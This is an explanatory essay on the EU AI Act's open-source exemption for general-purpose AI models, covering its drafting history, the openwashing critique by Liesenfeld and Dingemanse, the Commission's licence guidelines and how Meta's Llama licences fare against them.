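# The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and the charge that it invites openwashing

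## Which duties the AI Act lifts for open models, and how that was negotiated

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties increase with risk. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, the large models that chatbots and coding assistants run on. Developers who publish such a model under an open licence are exempt from part of that chapter. In 2024, the researchers Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse argued that this exemption rewards openwashing, which means presenting something as open when it is closed in ways that matter. The size of that reward depends on which duties the exemption removes, and it removes fairly few.

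A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives a rough test for the category. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the Act's unit of computation, and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that much computation. Such a model is small by current standards, so the category is wide. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, the label for the most capable models.

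A developer releasing a model mainly hands over its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and usually adapt it. If the developer publishes the weights but keeps everything else private, people call the model open-weight. Under the Act, a free and open-source licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission adds that the provider may not monetise the model.

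The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act's definitions, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cover any supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that "commercial" is broad enough to cover even a university group that uploads its model to a public repository. That is debatable, since the Commission's general guide to product law leaves out occasional supplies by hobbyists. But a company that offers free downloads is plainly covered, and without an exemption it would have the same duties as a competitor with a closed model.

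### The four carve-outs

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the four provisions of the Act that give open source special treatment: Articles 2(12), 25(4), 53(2) and 54(6).

Article 2(12), the exemption that sounds the most generous, takes AI systems released under free and open-source licences out of the Act altogether, unless the provider markets them as high-risk systems or they fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 contains the outright bans, for instance on social scoring, and Article 50 contains transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images and text. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". Its exclusions cover nearly everything that the Act regulates in a system. An open-source tool for ranking job applicants, for example, still has to meet every high-risk requirement.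 An open-source spam filter is exempt, but the Act would otherwise require almost nothing for it beyond some support for the AI literacy of the provider's staff.

Article 2(12) also covers only systems. A bare set of weights is a model, and it becomes part of a system when combined with other components, such as a user interface. Wernick and Meding complain that the Act draws this line badly and that machine-learning researchers do not use the words this way. Still, a company that publishes a general-purpose model cannot use Article 2(12) to escape the chapter on such models and has to rely on Article 53(2) instead.

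Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each third party whose tools, services, components or processes it uses, so that the provider gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. This would be impractical for a volunteer who maintains a free software library, since hundreds of companies might need an agreement. The article therefore exempts third parties who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence. Recital 89 repeats the exemption. (A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself.) According to the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, the developers of such tools "should be encouraged", but are not required, to write model cards and data sheets, the standard short descriptions of a model or a dataset.

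Both texts contain the reservation "other than general-purpose AI models". Oddly, the provider of an open general-purpose model can be exempt from the standing duty to document the model for companies that build on it, but by implication still owes a written agreement to any of those companies that turns it into a high-risk system. Article 25 does not explain how a provider is to reach agreements with people who download the model's weights anonymously.

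The openwashing dispute centres on the exemption in Article 53(2). Article 53(1) sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. Article 53(2) lifts two of them if the licence allows access, use, modification and distribution, and if the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. In the table, the AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A downstream provider is a company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system.

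| Duty under Article 53(1) | Who receives the document | Does an open model still owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| (b) Information on capabilities, limitations and integration | Downstream providers | No |
| (c) Policy for complying with EU copyright law | No named recipient; the provider must put it in place | Yes |
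| (d) Training-content summary | The public | Yes |

For a model with systemic risk the exemption falls away and the provider owes all four.

The technical documentation describes how the developer made and tested the model. The European Commission says it includes the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and Article 53(1) adds evaluation results. The file for downstream providers covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, input and output formats, required infrastructure, and the type and origin of its training data. The model's provider must supply this second file without being asked, though it may protect its trade secrets.

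Neither file is public, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires the authorities to keep what they receive confidential. The exemption in Article 53(2) therefore takes no document away from a journalist or outside researcher who wants to know how a company made its open model. The AI Office does lose a ready-made file, and downstream providers lose a manual. Exempt providers must still publish the training-content summary, the one document the Act promises to the public. They must also cooperate with the authorities under Article 53(3), so the AI Office can still question them, though they may not have the answers already written down.

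In exchange, providers must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. This only partly overlaps with the documentation they are excused from. The technical documentation also covers the training process, evaluation results, computing resources and energy consumption, none of which Article 53(2) lists among its conditions. A provider can therefore meet those conditions, as worded, without publishing its test results.

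The remaining exemption is for developers outside the EU, who must normally appoint an authorised representative there before they place a general-purpose model on the market, so that the AI Office has someone in the EU to contact. Paragraph 6 of *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* waives this duty for open models, again except those with systemic risk. An American or Chinese company with an exempt model therefore doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office or appoint a representative in the EU.

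Recital 102 gives two reasons for the exemption. The first is that open software and data, including models, can contribute to research and innovation and bring growth to the Union. The second is that general-purpose models under open licences "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness" once their weights and the information on their architecture and use are public, as quoted on Mishcon de Reya's page *Recital 102*. Only the second reason explains why the Act lifts these particular duties. A wish to help research could just as well have justified a subsidy, or lighter paperwork for small firms whatever their licence. But if publication has already made a model transparent, a separate file for the regulator looks redundant. The recital presumes this transparency without requiring anyone to show it, and much of the later criticism starts from that presumption.

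### From the 2021 proposal to the final wording

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained no exemption for open source. It had little need to exempt models, because it regulated AI systems by their intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models as such. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended the draft to general-purpose systems in its position. National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) dates the approval of that position to December 2022. The European Parliament introduced the open-source exemption.

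Parliament's two lead committees adopted their version on 11 May 2023. Access Partnership's *European Parliament Agrees Amendments to Artificial Intelligence Act* described it as a general exemption for free and open-source AI that did not cover high-risk uses or foundation models, the term then used for what the Act now calls general-purpose models. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Its text already had the structure of today's Article 2(12), exempting "AI components" under open licences unless a provider marketed them as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties.

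Parliament's text excluded foundation models from the exemption in a closing sentence. A new Article 28b, which Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation* reproduces, imposed its requirements on every foundation model, including those "provided under free and open source licences". Had this become law, the maintainer of a small library would have been exempt, while the publisher of an open language model would have had the same obligations as OpenAI. The openwashing charge in its present form could hardly have arisen, because an open licence would have given the provider of a large model no legal advantage.

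Open-source organisations immediately objected to parts of this. On the day of the vote, Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known licences for sharing text and images, argued in *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023) that developing free software together, or merely putting it in a public repository, should not bring anyone under the Act. It was more careful about large models, where it acknowledged the policymakers' concerns.

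Six weeks later, on 26 July 2023, Creative Commons issued a position paper with GitHub, the largest code-sharing site; Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site; EleutherAI, which trains open models; LAION, which publishes open datasets; and Open Future, a European think tank. According to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), the foundation-model rules prompted the paper, which was addressed to the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text. The signatories accepted that safeguards were necessary, but GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat upstream projects "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems", which would hurt individual developers and non-profit researchers most. The paper also argued that overbroad duties favour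 closed, proprietary development, as VentureBeat's *Hugging Face, GitHub and more unite to defend open source* reported. Volunteer projects usually cannot pay for the compliance staff and audits that a large company can.

GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so some of the coalition's members had a commercial interest in the outcome. That does not make the coalition's argument wrong, but the argument supports a narrower exemption than the one that followed. Its points about volunteers, non-profits and individual developers support relief for those groups, while Article 53(2) contains no test of size or purpose. A multinational with a suitable licence qualifies on the same terms as a research collective.

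There was also opposition on safety grounds. Morrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source*, quoted an AI expert who thought open source incompatible with safe deployment, because nobody can easily take responsibility for misuse. Extra paperwork for the AI Office would not answer this objection, since it is to releasing weights at all, but the objection explains why some people wanted open foundation models to carry full duties.

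The political deal that negotiators struck in December 2023 kept Parliament's principle that an open licence does not excuse a powerful model, but applied it only to models with systemic risk. For other open models, the coalition's side won an exemption from the two documentation duties. The copyright policy and the training-content summary remained mandatory for everyone. The texts don't show who gave way to whom, so crediting the July paper with the result would be a guess.

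An early 2024 draft of the exemption, shown on Algolia's *Article 52c* page, differs from today's Article 53(2) in three small ways. The draft lifts all the duties "with the exception of letters (c) and (d)", while the final text lists the lifted duties as (a) and (b), which has the same effect. The draft also covers models "made accessible to the public" under a "free and open licence", while the final text says "released" and requires a "free and open-source licence".

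The change from "open" to "open-source" replaced a loose expression with one that has had a settled meaning among programmers for decades. An "open licence" can have almost any permissive terms. There is little evidence that the legislators tightened the test on purpose. The draft of recital 89 used "free and open licence" in one sentence and "free and open-source tools" in the next, which looks like loose drafting that somebody later tidied up. The four permissions that the licence must grant are the same in both versions. But the change put into the law a term that programmers already had firm views about, which gave critics a standard to hold the exemption to.

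The draft required only providers of models with systemic risk to show the Commission an alternative way of complying if they did not follow an approved code of practice. The final Article 53(4) extends this requirement to all providers of general-purpose models, so an exempt open-model provider that does not follow the code must still show how it meets its copyright and summary duties.

### The law in December 2026

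The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before that date. Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories of the code of practice as acting in good faith during that first year. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Calling a model open source without meeting the conditions of Article 53(2) has therefore carried a financial risk only since August 2026.

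A week earlier, on 27 July 2026, the EU's first major revision of the Act had entered into force. Legislators had spent months looking for ways to simplify the Act, but the full text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the exemption for open models in Articles 2(12), 53(1), 53(2) and 54(6) unchanged.

The amended Article 25(4), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, adds "AI model" to the list of things whose suppliers must sign a written agreement. The exemption for open tools and components keeps its old wording, which mentions models only to exclude general-purpose ones. It may therefore be unclear whether a small, specialised model published under an open licence is a "component", which is exempt, or an "AI model", which is not. Recital 89 suggests "component", since it would make little sense to exclude general-purpose models from a group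 that contained no models. Breaches of Article 25(4) have also become punishable by fines. However, the Omnibus postponed the whole article, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for those in regulated products.

The exemption in Article 2(12) now covers less, although its wording has not changed. It excludes systems that fall under Article 5, to which the Omnibus added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider is liable if it built the system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The bans apply to open-source systems too, but under Recital 12 of the Omnibus, when users get around the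 safeguards, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system (the recital gives "open-source releases" as an example). Unlike a company that runs an image generator on its own servers, a developer whose weights are already on thousands of private machines cannot block a workaround the day it learns of it.

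## Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's argument that the exemption rewards openwashing

Michelle Thorne, an internet-policy scholar, coined the word "openwashing" in 2009, fifteen years before the AI Act, modelling it on "greenwashing", in which a company advertises environmental virtues it lacks. The Open University reproduces her definition: "to spin a product or company as open, although it is not". An early example was a marketing campaign for Berlin whose terms of use contradicted its slogan, "be open. be free. be Berlin". In June 2009 Thorne added Coca-Cola's "Open Happiness" advertisements. She explained that "openness" was easy to abuse because it had no strict definition and no organisation in charge of one, whereas the Free Software Foundation maintained a written definition of free software.

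Campaigners for open government data soon took up the word. Boswarva, who writes about open data, calls it a pejorative for organisations that want credit for openness without meeting its minimum criteria. In 2017 the researcher Maximilian Heimstädt looked for openwashing in the open-data programmes of New York, London and Berlin, and found that all three governments published harmless data to appear transparent while withholding sensitive records. Critics now make much the same complaint about AI companies, saying that they publish real and often useful material but leave out the parts that would let outsiders check their work.

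Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, objected that people can use the word "openwashing" to question whether an initiative is authentically open without ever stating what openness requires. He blamed the word "open" itself, writing in an essay quoted by the London School of Economics (LSE) blog (2013) that few English words "pack as much ambiguity and sexiness". The objection applies to AI because nobody can show that a company has falsely called a model open without first settling which parts of the model "open" covers.

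For ordinary software, the accepted definition of open source was source code under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit, but people still argued over the term. The software researcher Dirk Riehle (2024) sees the openwashing charge as part of an old "cultural war" among open-source developers, some of whom want to reserve the name for software that a community develops and owns, which would exclude companies that publish their code but keep control of the project. Some accusations of openwashing may therefore be attempts to tighten a definition that the accused company has met. The dispute over language models differs because its critics mostly complain about missing material, such as training data and code, and care less about who runs the project.

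### What the 2024 survey measured

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, of the Centre for Language Studies at Radboud University in the Netherlands, began ranking chat models by openness in July 2023. In *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), they extended the ranking to 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers described them as open, with OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed reference points. They presented the paper at FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

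Liesenfeld and Dingemanse judged each system on 14 dimensions, using only what its maker had published. Anyone could propose a judgement with a link to the evidence, and a specialist reviewed it before it went online. An "open" judgement earns 1 point, "partial" 0.5 and "closed" 0, for a maximum of 14. Several dimensions concern instruction tuning, which is further training that turns a base model, a raw text predictor, into an assistant that follows requests. Most image generators have no such step, so for these the researchers instead checked whether the maker documents its watermarking and prompt filtering.

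The paper's worked example compares BloomZ, from the international research collaboration BigScience, with Meta's Llama 2. Both makers called their model open source. The published judgements were these:

| Dimension | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Open | Closed |
| Base-model training data | Open | Closed |
| Base-model weights | Open | Partial |
| Instruction-tuning data | Open | Closed |
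| Instruction-tuned weights | Partial | Partial |
| Licence | Partial | Closed |
| Code documentation | Open | Closed |
| Architecture | Open | Partial |
| Preprint | Open | Partial |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Open | Closed |
| Model card | Open | Partial |
| Data sheet | Open | Closed |
| Software package | Closed | Closed |
| Access through an API | Open | Partial |
| **Score** | **12** | **3** |

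Counting each open judgement as one point and each partial judgement as half a point, BloomZ scores 12, from eleven open judgements and two partial ones. Llama 2 scores 3, from six partial judgements and no open ones. Meta published scripts for running Llama 2 but not the code that trained it. It described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources and did not release the roughly one million human comparisons it used for tuning. Anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a form. The BloomZ team documented both its training data and its tuning data, and published peer-reviewed papers, one of which estimated the carbon footprint of the training.

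Some of these judgements are open to dispute. The paper describes BloomZ's instruction-tuned weights as openly available but rates them "partial". The scoring guide gives full marks to OSI-approved licences and to "responsible AI" licences, which forbid harmful uses. BloomZ's code has the first kind and its weights have the second, but it gets only half a point for licensing. Correcting both judgements would raise its total score to 13, a change that hardly matters beside a gap of nine points.

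OLMo 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, came first in the survey with 12.5 points. According to *How Open Are Open Models?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, only OLMo and another research model, AmberChat, had fully open code, data, weights and licence. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reported that Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low. Google's Gemma 7B scored 3.5, Cohere's Command R+ scored 3 and Meta's Llama 3 scored 2.5, while ChatGPT, a closed model, scored 0.5. But Microsoft and Mistral each had one model near the middle. Microsoft's Phi 3 scored 6 and its Orca 2 scored 3.5, while Mistral 7B scored 5.5 and Mixtral scored 4.

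Stable Diffusion was far more open than the other image generators. Outside researchers had been able to audit its training images and had found misogynistic and pornographic material among them. This audit is the paper's best evidence that openness about data has practical value, since nobody could have done it with the weights alone.

### From legal relief to a diluted standard

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that exempting open models from some of the AI Act's duties gives every provider a reason to want its model to count as open, whether or not it cares about openness. They feared that qualifying would depend entirely on the licence, which covers only what the owner chooses to release. A company could then put an approved licence on the weights, which are billions of numbers that no human can read, and keep the data and the training code to itself. It would get the legal benefits of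 open source while outsiders learned almost nothing about how it made the model.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also expected companies to lobby for a weaker standard. Their precedent is fair-trade coffee, which began as a grassroots effort to get farmers better terms. Within a decade, multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted the label and, according to the sociologist Daniel Jaffee, co-opted the movement mainly by weakening its standards. If the same happened to open source, small teams that document their work fully would lose attention and funding to companies that had done less to earn the same label.

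Llama, the paper's main example, is a poor illustration of the loophole because Llama 2's licence was rated "closed", and an open licence is what is supposed to qualify a model for the exemption. Mistral 7B fits the argument better, since its weights and licence are open but both sets of its training data are closed. BloomZ's weights licence forbids some uses, while the Act requires a licence that lets anyone use the model. Depending on how strictly the Commission reads that condition, Mistral 7B could get the exemption with 5.5 points for openness while BloomZ, with 12, could miss it.

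The evidence on lobbying is thin. As an example of the pressure they expected on the AI Office, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite the July 2023 position paper from Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and their allies. But two of its signatories, EleutherAI and LAION, were behind some of the most open models in the survey, so they are unlikely to push for a weaker standard of openness. The comparison with coffee certification is also inexact, because a private certifier can loosen its own standard when a large customer asks, whereas only Parliament and Council can amend the conditions in Article 53(2). Companies would find it easier to influence how the Commission interprets those conditions, so the paper was right to name the AI Office as the likely target.

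Timing also complicates the argument. Google was marketing its language model BERT as open source in 2018, and Meta announced Llama 2 as open source in July 2023, when Parliament's text still denied foundation models any open-source exemption. These companies evidently wanted the label for other reasons, such as publicity and goodwill among developers. The exemption may have given them another reason, but a survey of models released before the Act applied cannot show how much it influenced them.

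### Grading openness instead of declaring it

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse propose that regulators treat openness as composite and graded. A model has many parts that its maker can publish or withhold, and each part can be more or less open. A regulator could score the parts and add up the points, as they do, or sort the totals into bands like those on the EU's energy labels for appliances. It could also set a minimum score for legal purposes. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reject any test based on a single feature, such as a licence or the availability of weights. They also admit that companies can game scores, and predict that firms will argue that whatever is easiest to publish should count most.

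Their own data show how this could happen. OpenChat 3.5, a model from Tsinghua University built on Mistral 7B, scored 9.5 out of 14 and tied for fourth place in a later version of the ranking, even though both sets of training data were closed and it had no data sheet. It earned points in other categories, for example with a peer-reviewed paper and a software package. If the law granted the exemption at 7 points, OpenChat would qualify without disclosing any of the data that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider most important.

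They suggest giving training data more weight where it matters, which would help. The surer fix is to make data disclosure compulsory, but then the regulator has a list of required components again and no longer needs the total. Article 53(2) is already such a list, only a short one. The licence, the two sets of weights and the architecture are four of the 14 dimensions, and the information on the model's use overlaps with a fifth, the model card. So the survey is more useful to a legislator as a guide to what the list leaves out than as a scoring system. (The OSI chose a yes-or-no definition for AI later in 2024.)

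### Checking the argument against the final Act

The paper quotes a February 2024 draft, and some of its legal claims do not hold for the final Act. Its most important mistake is the claim that open providers would have to provide a summary of training content "instead" of technical documentation, as if a vague duty replaced a strict one. Providers of closed models must provide both documents, and Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) correctly note in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the exemption leaves the summary in place. The early-2024 drafting already had this structure, so a later change in the law does not explain the mistake.

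The paper also begins its account of the Act by listing conformity assessment and human oversight among the burdens that general-purpose providers would face and could partly escape through open-source status. Both requirements apply to high-risk systems, which get no relief from an open licence. Including them makes the exemption look much bigger than it is.

A third problem with the argument is its claim that exempt companies escape scientific scrutiny. Radboud University's public summary of the research, *'Open-washing' generative AI*, repeats the claim and says they escape public scrutiny too. But the technical documentation is confidential, so scientists lose nothing when a provider does not have to write it. The paper also leaves out the rule that models with systemic risk lose the exemption, so its argument does not apply to the most powerful models.

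The paper understates the exemption in one respect. It discusses only the technical documentation and does not mention that open providers are also exempt from informing downstream providers about, for instance, the origin of the training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that some smaller companies had stopped developing their own models and were building on Meta's or Mistral's, and so inherited the gaps in what outsiders knew about the training data. The duty to inform downstream providers could have filled part of those gaps, but the exemption removes it for the models that other companies can most easily build on.

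The central point still holds after these corrections. A company can satisfy Article 53(2) without publishing its training code, data or test results, and it then has fewer obligations than a provider of a closed model. The size of this reward is unclear, though. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs, but these are upper figures for the Act's requirements in general and do not show how much open providers save on the two files they are exempt from writing. A company that could sell exclusive access to a valuable model would be foolish to give the weights away just to avoid this paperwork. The exemption is more likely to affect companies that have already decided to release their weights. They get the full relief once they do so, and publishing more, as the OLMo team did, brings no further relief under this provision.

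### The European index and the avoidance taxonomy

Most of the later evidence comes from the same two researchers. In an October 2024 guide, Dingemanse (2024) repeated the BloomZ comparison with Llama 3.1 and concluded that no reasonable definition would make Llama open source. In February 2025, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced the European Open Source AI Index, a larger, searchable successor to their ranking. Their own research centre and the Dutch Research Council support the index, which is not an EU body despite its name and has no role under the Act.

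By August 2026 the index listed about 120 model families, apparently in order from most to least open. YuLan-Mini (from a school of Renmin University in China), the Swiss model Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo are near the top. Llama 4, Google's Gemma, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3 are in the lower half, and Alibaba's Qwen is close to the bottom. In December 2025 Dingemanse and Liesenfeld credited the Mistral 3 family with filling a gap for high-performance European models, but found that it set no new standard for openness.

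Some models from big companies rank well above the bottom of the newer list. Meta has two entries among the first twenty, a speech-recognition system and a family of small language models, and OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is close behind. A company may document a minor research model thoroughly and reveal little about its flagship. This fits the view that commercial value and legal exposure determine how much a company discloses, and it suggests that companies can disclose more when they want to.

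The last entry on the list is Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld accused in August 2025 of setting "a new record in open-washing". The index gives its underlying model as undisclosed. The exemption in Article 53(2) depends on published weights, so the worst offender on their list cannot claim it. Openwashing as a marketing habit is much wider than the legal loophole, and everyday use of the word reflects this. When Baba Aissa (2026) explained it to French readers in July 2026, in *L'imprécision mène à « l'open-washing »*, the complaint was simply that many companies claim open source and share only weights.

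Yew and colleagues offer the most developed legal support for the charge. They study "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and sort the ways around the AI Act into three groups: staying outside its scope, fitting into an exemption, and landing in a less regulated category. To be included, a tactic must comply with the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and make economic sense. They list openwashing among the tactics that exploit exemptions. They reason that the Act favours open source because it helps research and growth, so a company that takes the exemption but gives the public little of value fails to provide the benefit that justifies it.

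Yew and colleagues add some variants the 2024 paper did not consider. A company might release a model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run, or leave out the safety classifiers and watermarking tools that a European business would need in order to use it. It might also give a model away to undercut competitors, which some call "AI dumping". Yew and colleagues present these as hypotheses and say there is little documentation so far of companies avoiding the Act in practice. For openwashing they rely partly on earlier critics, including Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

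Whether releasing only the weights defeats the law's purpose is also debatable. Stanford's Alpaca, one of the Allen Institute's Tülu models and the Finnish-led Poro 2 all build on Llama weights, so even a sparsely documented release can contribute to research, which is one purpose in recital 102. It fails the other purpose, transparency, which the recital presumes open models provide.

Yew and colleagues also count restrictive licences and sign-up forms among the methods of openwashing, but these don't fit well in a list of lawful tactics. A company that claims the exemption with a licence that falls short of Article 53(2) still owes both files. If it doesn't keep them, it is breaking the law, not using a gap in the Act.

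## Which licences qualify: the Commission's guidelines and Meta's Llama

Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, but it does not specify how many conditions such a licence may impose. The European Commission answered that question in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the reading of the Act set out in the guidelines, so in practice a company that wants the exemption has to satisfy the Commission first.

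The Commission looks at the licence, whether the provider makes money from the model, and what the provider has published. A model that fails on any of these points does not get the exemption.

### Four rights and a safety exception

The licence must give everyone four rights. Access means that anyone can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may verify users for safety or security, but the checks must not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. Use means that the provider guarantees not to use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model or to charge them for it. Modification means that anyone can alter the model freely, and distribution means that they can pass it on, altered or not. The provider can require credit. It can also require anyone who passes the model on to keep the same or comparable terms, which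 is known as copyleft. Without a copyleft clause, a company that alters the model can sell its version under a closed licence.

The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: restricting use to non-commercial or research purposes, banning redistribution, requiring an extra licence above a certain number of users, and requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses. A licence that withholds one of the four rights is not free and open-source under the Act, no matter how many people are affected.

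Many AI developers also forbid harmful uses, and the guidelines are unclear on this point. Paragraph 80 states that the licence should allow use "without any restrictions" apart from those that ensure credit and copyleft, which seems to rule out any list of forbidden uses. Yet paragraph 84 lets licensors add "specific, safety-oriented terms" for applications that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly single out particular users.

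The Commission does not explain how paragraphs 80 and 84 fit together. The sensible reading is that paragraph 84 is an exception to paragraph 80, because otherwise it would have no effect. On that reading, a licence could still qualify if it banned using the model to develop biological weapons, but not if it banned use by the provider's competitors or for a lawful business that the provider merely finds distasteful. Many restrictions between these extremes are hard to classify, because whether each clause is "proportionate" is a matter of judgement and the Commission gives no worked examples.

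The OSI's definition of open-source software is stricter on this point, because it forbids licences to discriminate against any field of endeavour, even a dangerous one. A licence that bars dangerous uses could therefore count as free and open-source under the Commission's guidelines but not under the OSI's definition.

### Money, personal data and published information

On money the Commission is the stricter of the two. The OSI has no objection to a company selling open-source software, but recital 103 of the Act withholds the exemption from components that a provider supplies for a price or "otherwise monetised". The Commission applies this to models and counts these arrangements as monetisation:

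- free academic use combined with payment for commercial use, or for use above a certain scale;
- paid support or other services without which the model would not work, or which users must buy to get access;
- hosting the model only on the provider's own platform, if users must pay there or see paid advertisements.

A provider may sell support, plug-ins or a premium version with advanced features, provided that the free model remains fully usable without them. This allows the common business strategy of giving away a decent model and charging for a better one. The monetisation rule does not apply to transactions between microenterprises, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than ten staff and very small turnover or assets.

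Most of these arrangements would fail anyway, because a licence that charges for commercial use does not grant a free right of use, and a model available only on a paid platform has no public weights. The Commission treats a requirement to hand over personal data to get the model like a price too, unless the provider processes the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. Recital 103 also accepts processing for compatibility and interoperability. A sign-up form like the one Meta used for Llama 2 could therefore lose a provider the exemption even if the licence itself qualified, depending on what the provider did with the names and addresses.

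The last test requires the weights and the information on architecture and use to be public, in a form clear and specific enough for people to exercise the four rights. The Commission says information on use must cover at least the model's input and output modalities (text or images, for example), its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system, such as instructions and required infrastructure.

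Under the exemption, downstream providers don't receive the usual documentation, but the model's provider must publish information on many of the same subjects. The main subject missing from the published information is the type and origin of the training data.

### Meta's Llama licences, clause by clause

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use, copy, distribute and modify the model. This grant on its own would cover all four rights, but the conditions that follow limit them.

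The best-known restriction, in Section 2, applies to any company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release. Such a company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion", and has no rights until Meta agrees. Users are counted only once, so a start-up that passes 700 million later keeps its rights to that version. People who receive Llama as part of a finished product are also exempt.

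Only a few of the largest technology companies could ever have enough users to trigger this condition. It first appeared in the licence for Llama 2, when Fortune (2023) reported it as a move to lock out rivals, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* repeats it. The Commission's guidelines disqualify licences with such a condition. Their example, additional licensing "if monthly active users exceed a certain number", resembles Meta's clause so closely that the drafters very probably had Llama in mind.

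The licence also incorporates an acceptable-use policy, and Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks it. Some of the prohibitions in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), such as those on weapons, would probably come under the safety exception. Others are broader than any risk they address. For example, the policy prohibits all use in nuclear industries and applications, which seems disproportionate because it would stop an electricity company from using Llama 4 to summarise a nuclear power station's maintenance reports.

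The same policy withholds the licence's rights to multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so a European developer has no licence for either. (In Llama 3.2, a similar clause affected only the versions that read images.) End users are exempt from the restriction, so a European can use a product that an American company built on Llama 4 but cannot build one. The restriction fails the access test, since the Commission requires access for anyone interested and says that even a security check must not discriminate by country of origin. It would also be strange for EU law to reward a model for openness when its licence excludes Europeans.

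The remaining terms matter less. Anyone who distributes Llama or a product containing it must display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama, or even just its outputs, to train or improve a model they distribute must begin that model's name with "Llama". The Commission accepts requirements to give credit, but it mainly has copyright notices in mind, and compulsory branding of other people's models goes further. Meta also ends the licence of anyone who sues it or another company claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, has a milder version that ends only the patent licence.

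Meta has nevertheless called Llama open source since 2023. Fortune reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued at the launch of Llama 2 that open source drives innovation because it lets more developers build with new technology. Meta describes the licence as permissive, with "certain restrictions" to ensure responsible use. When the OSI published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024, Meta replied that no single definition existed and that older ones did not fit modern models.

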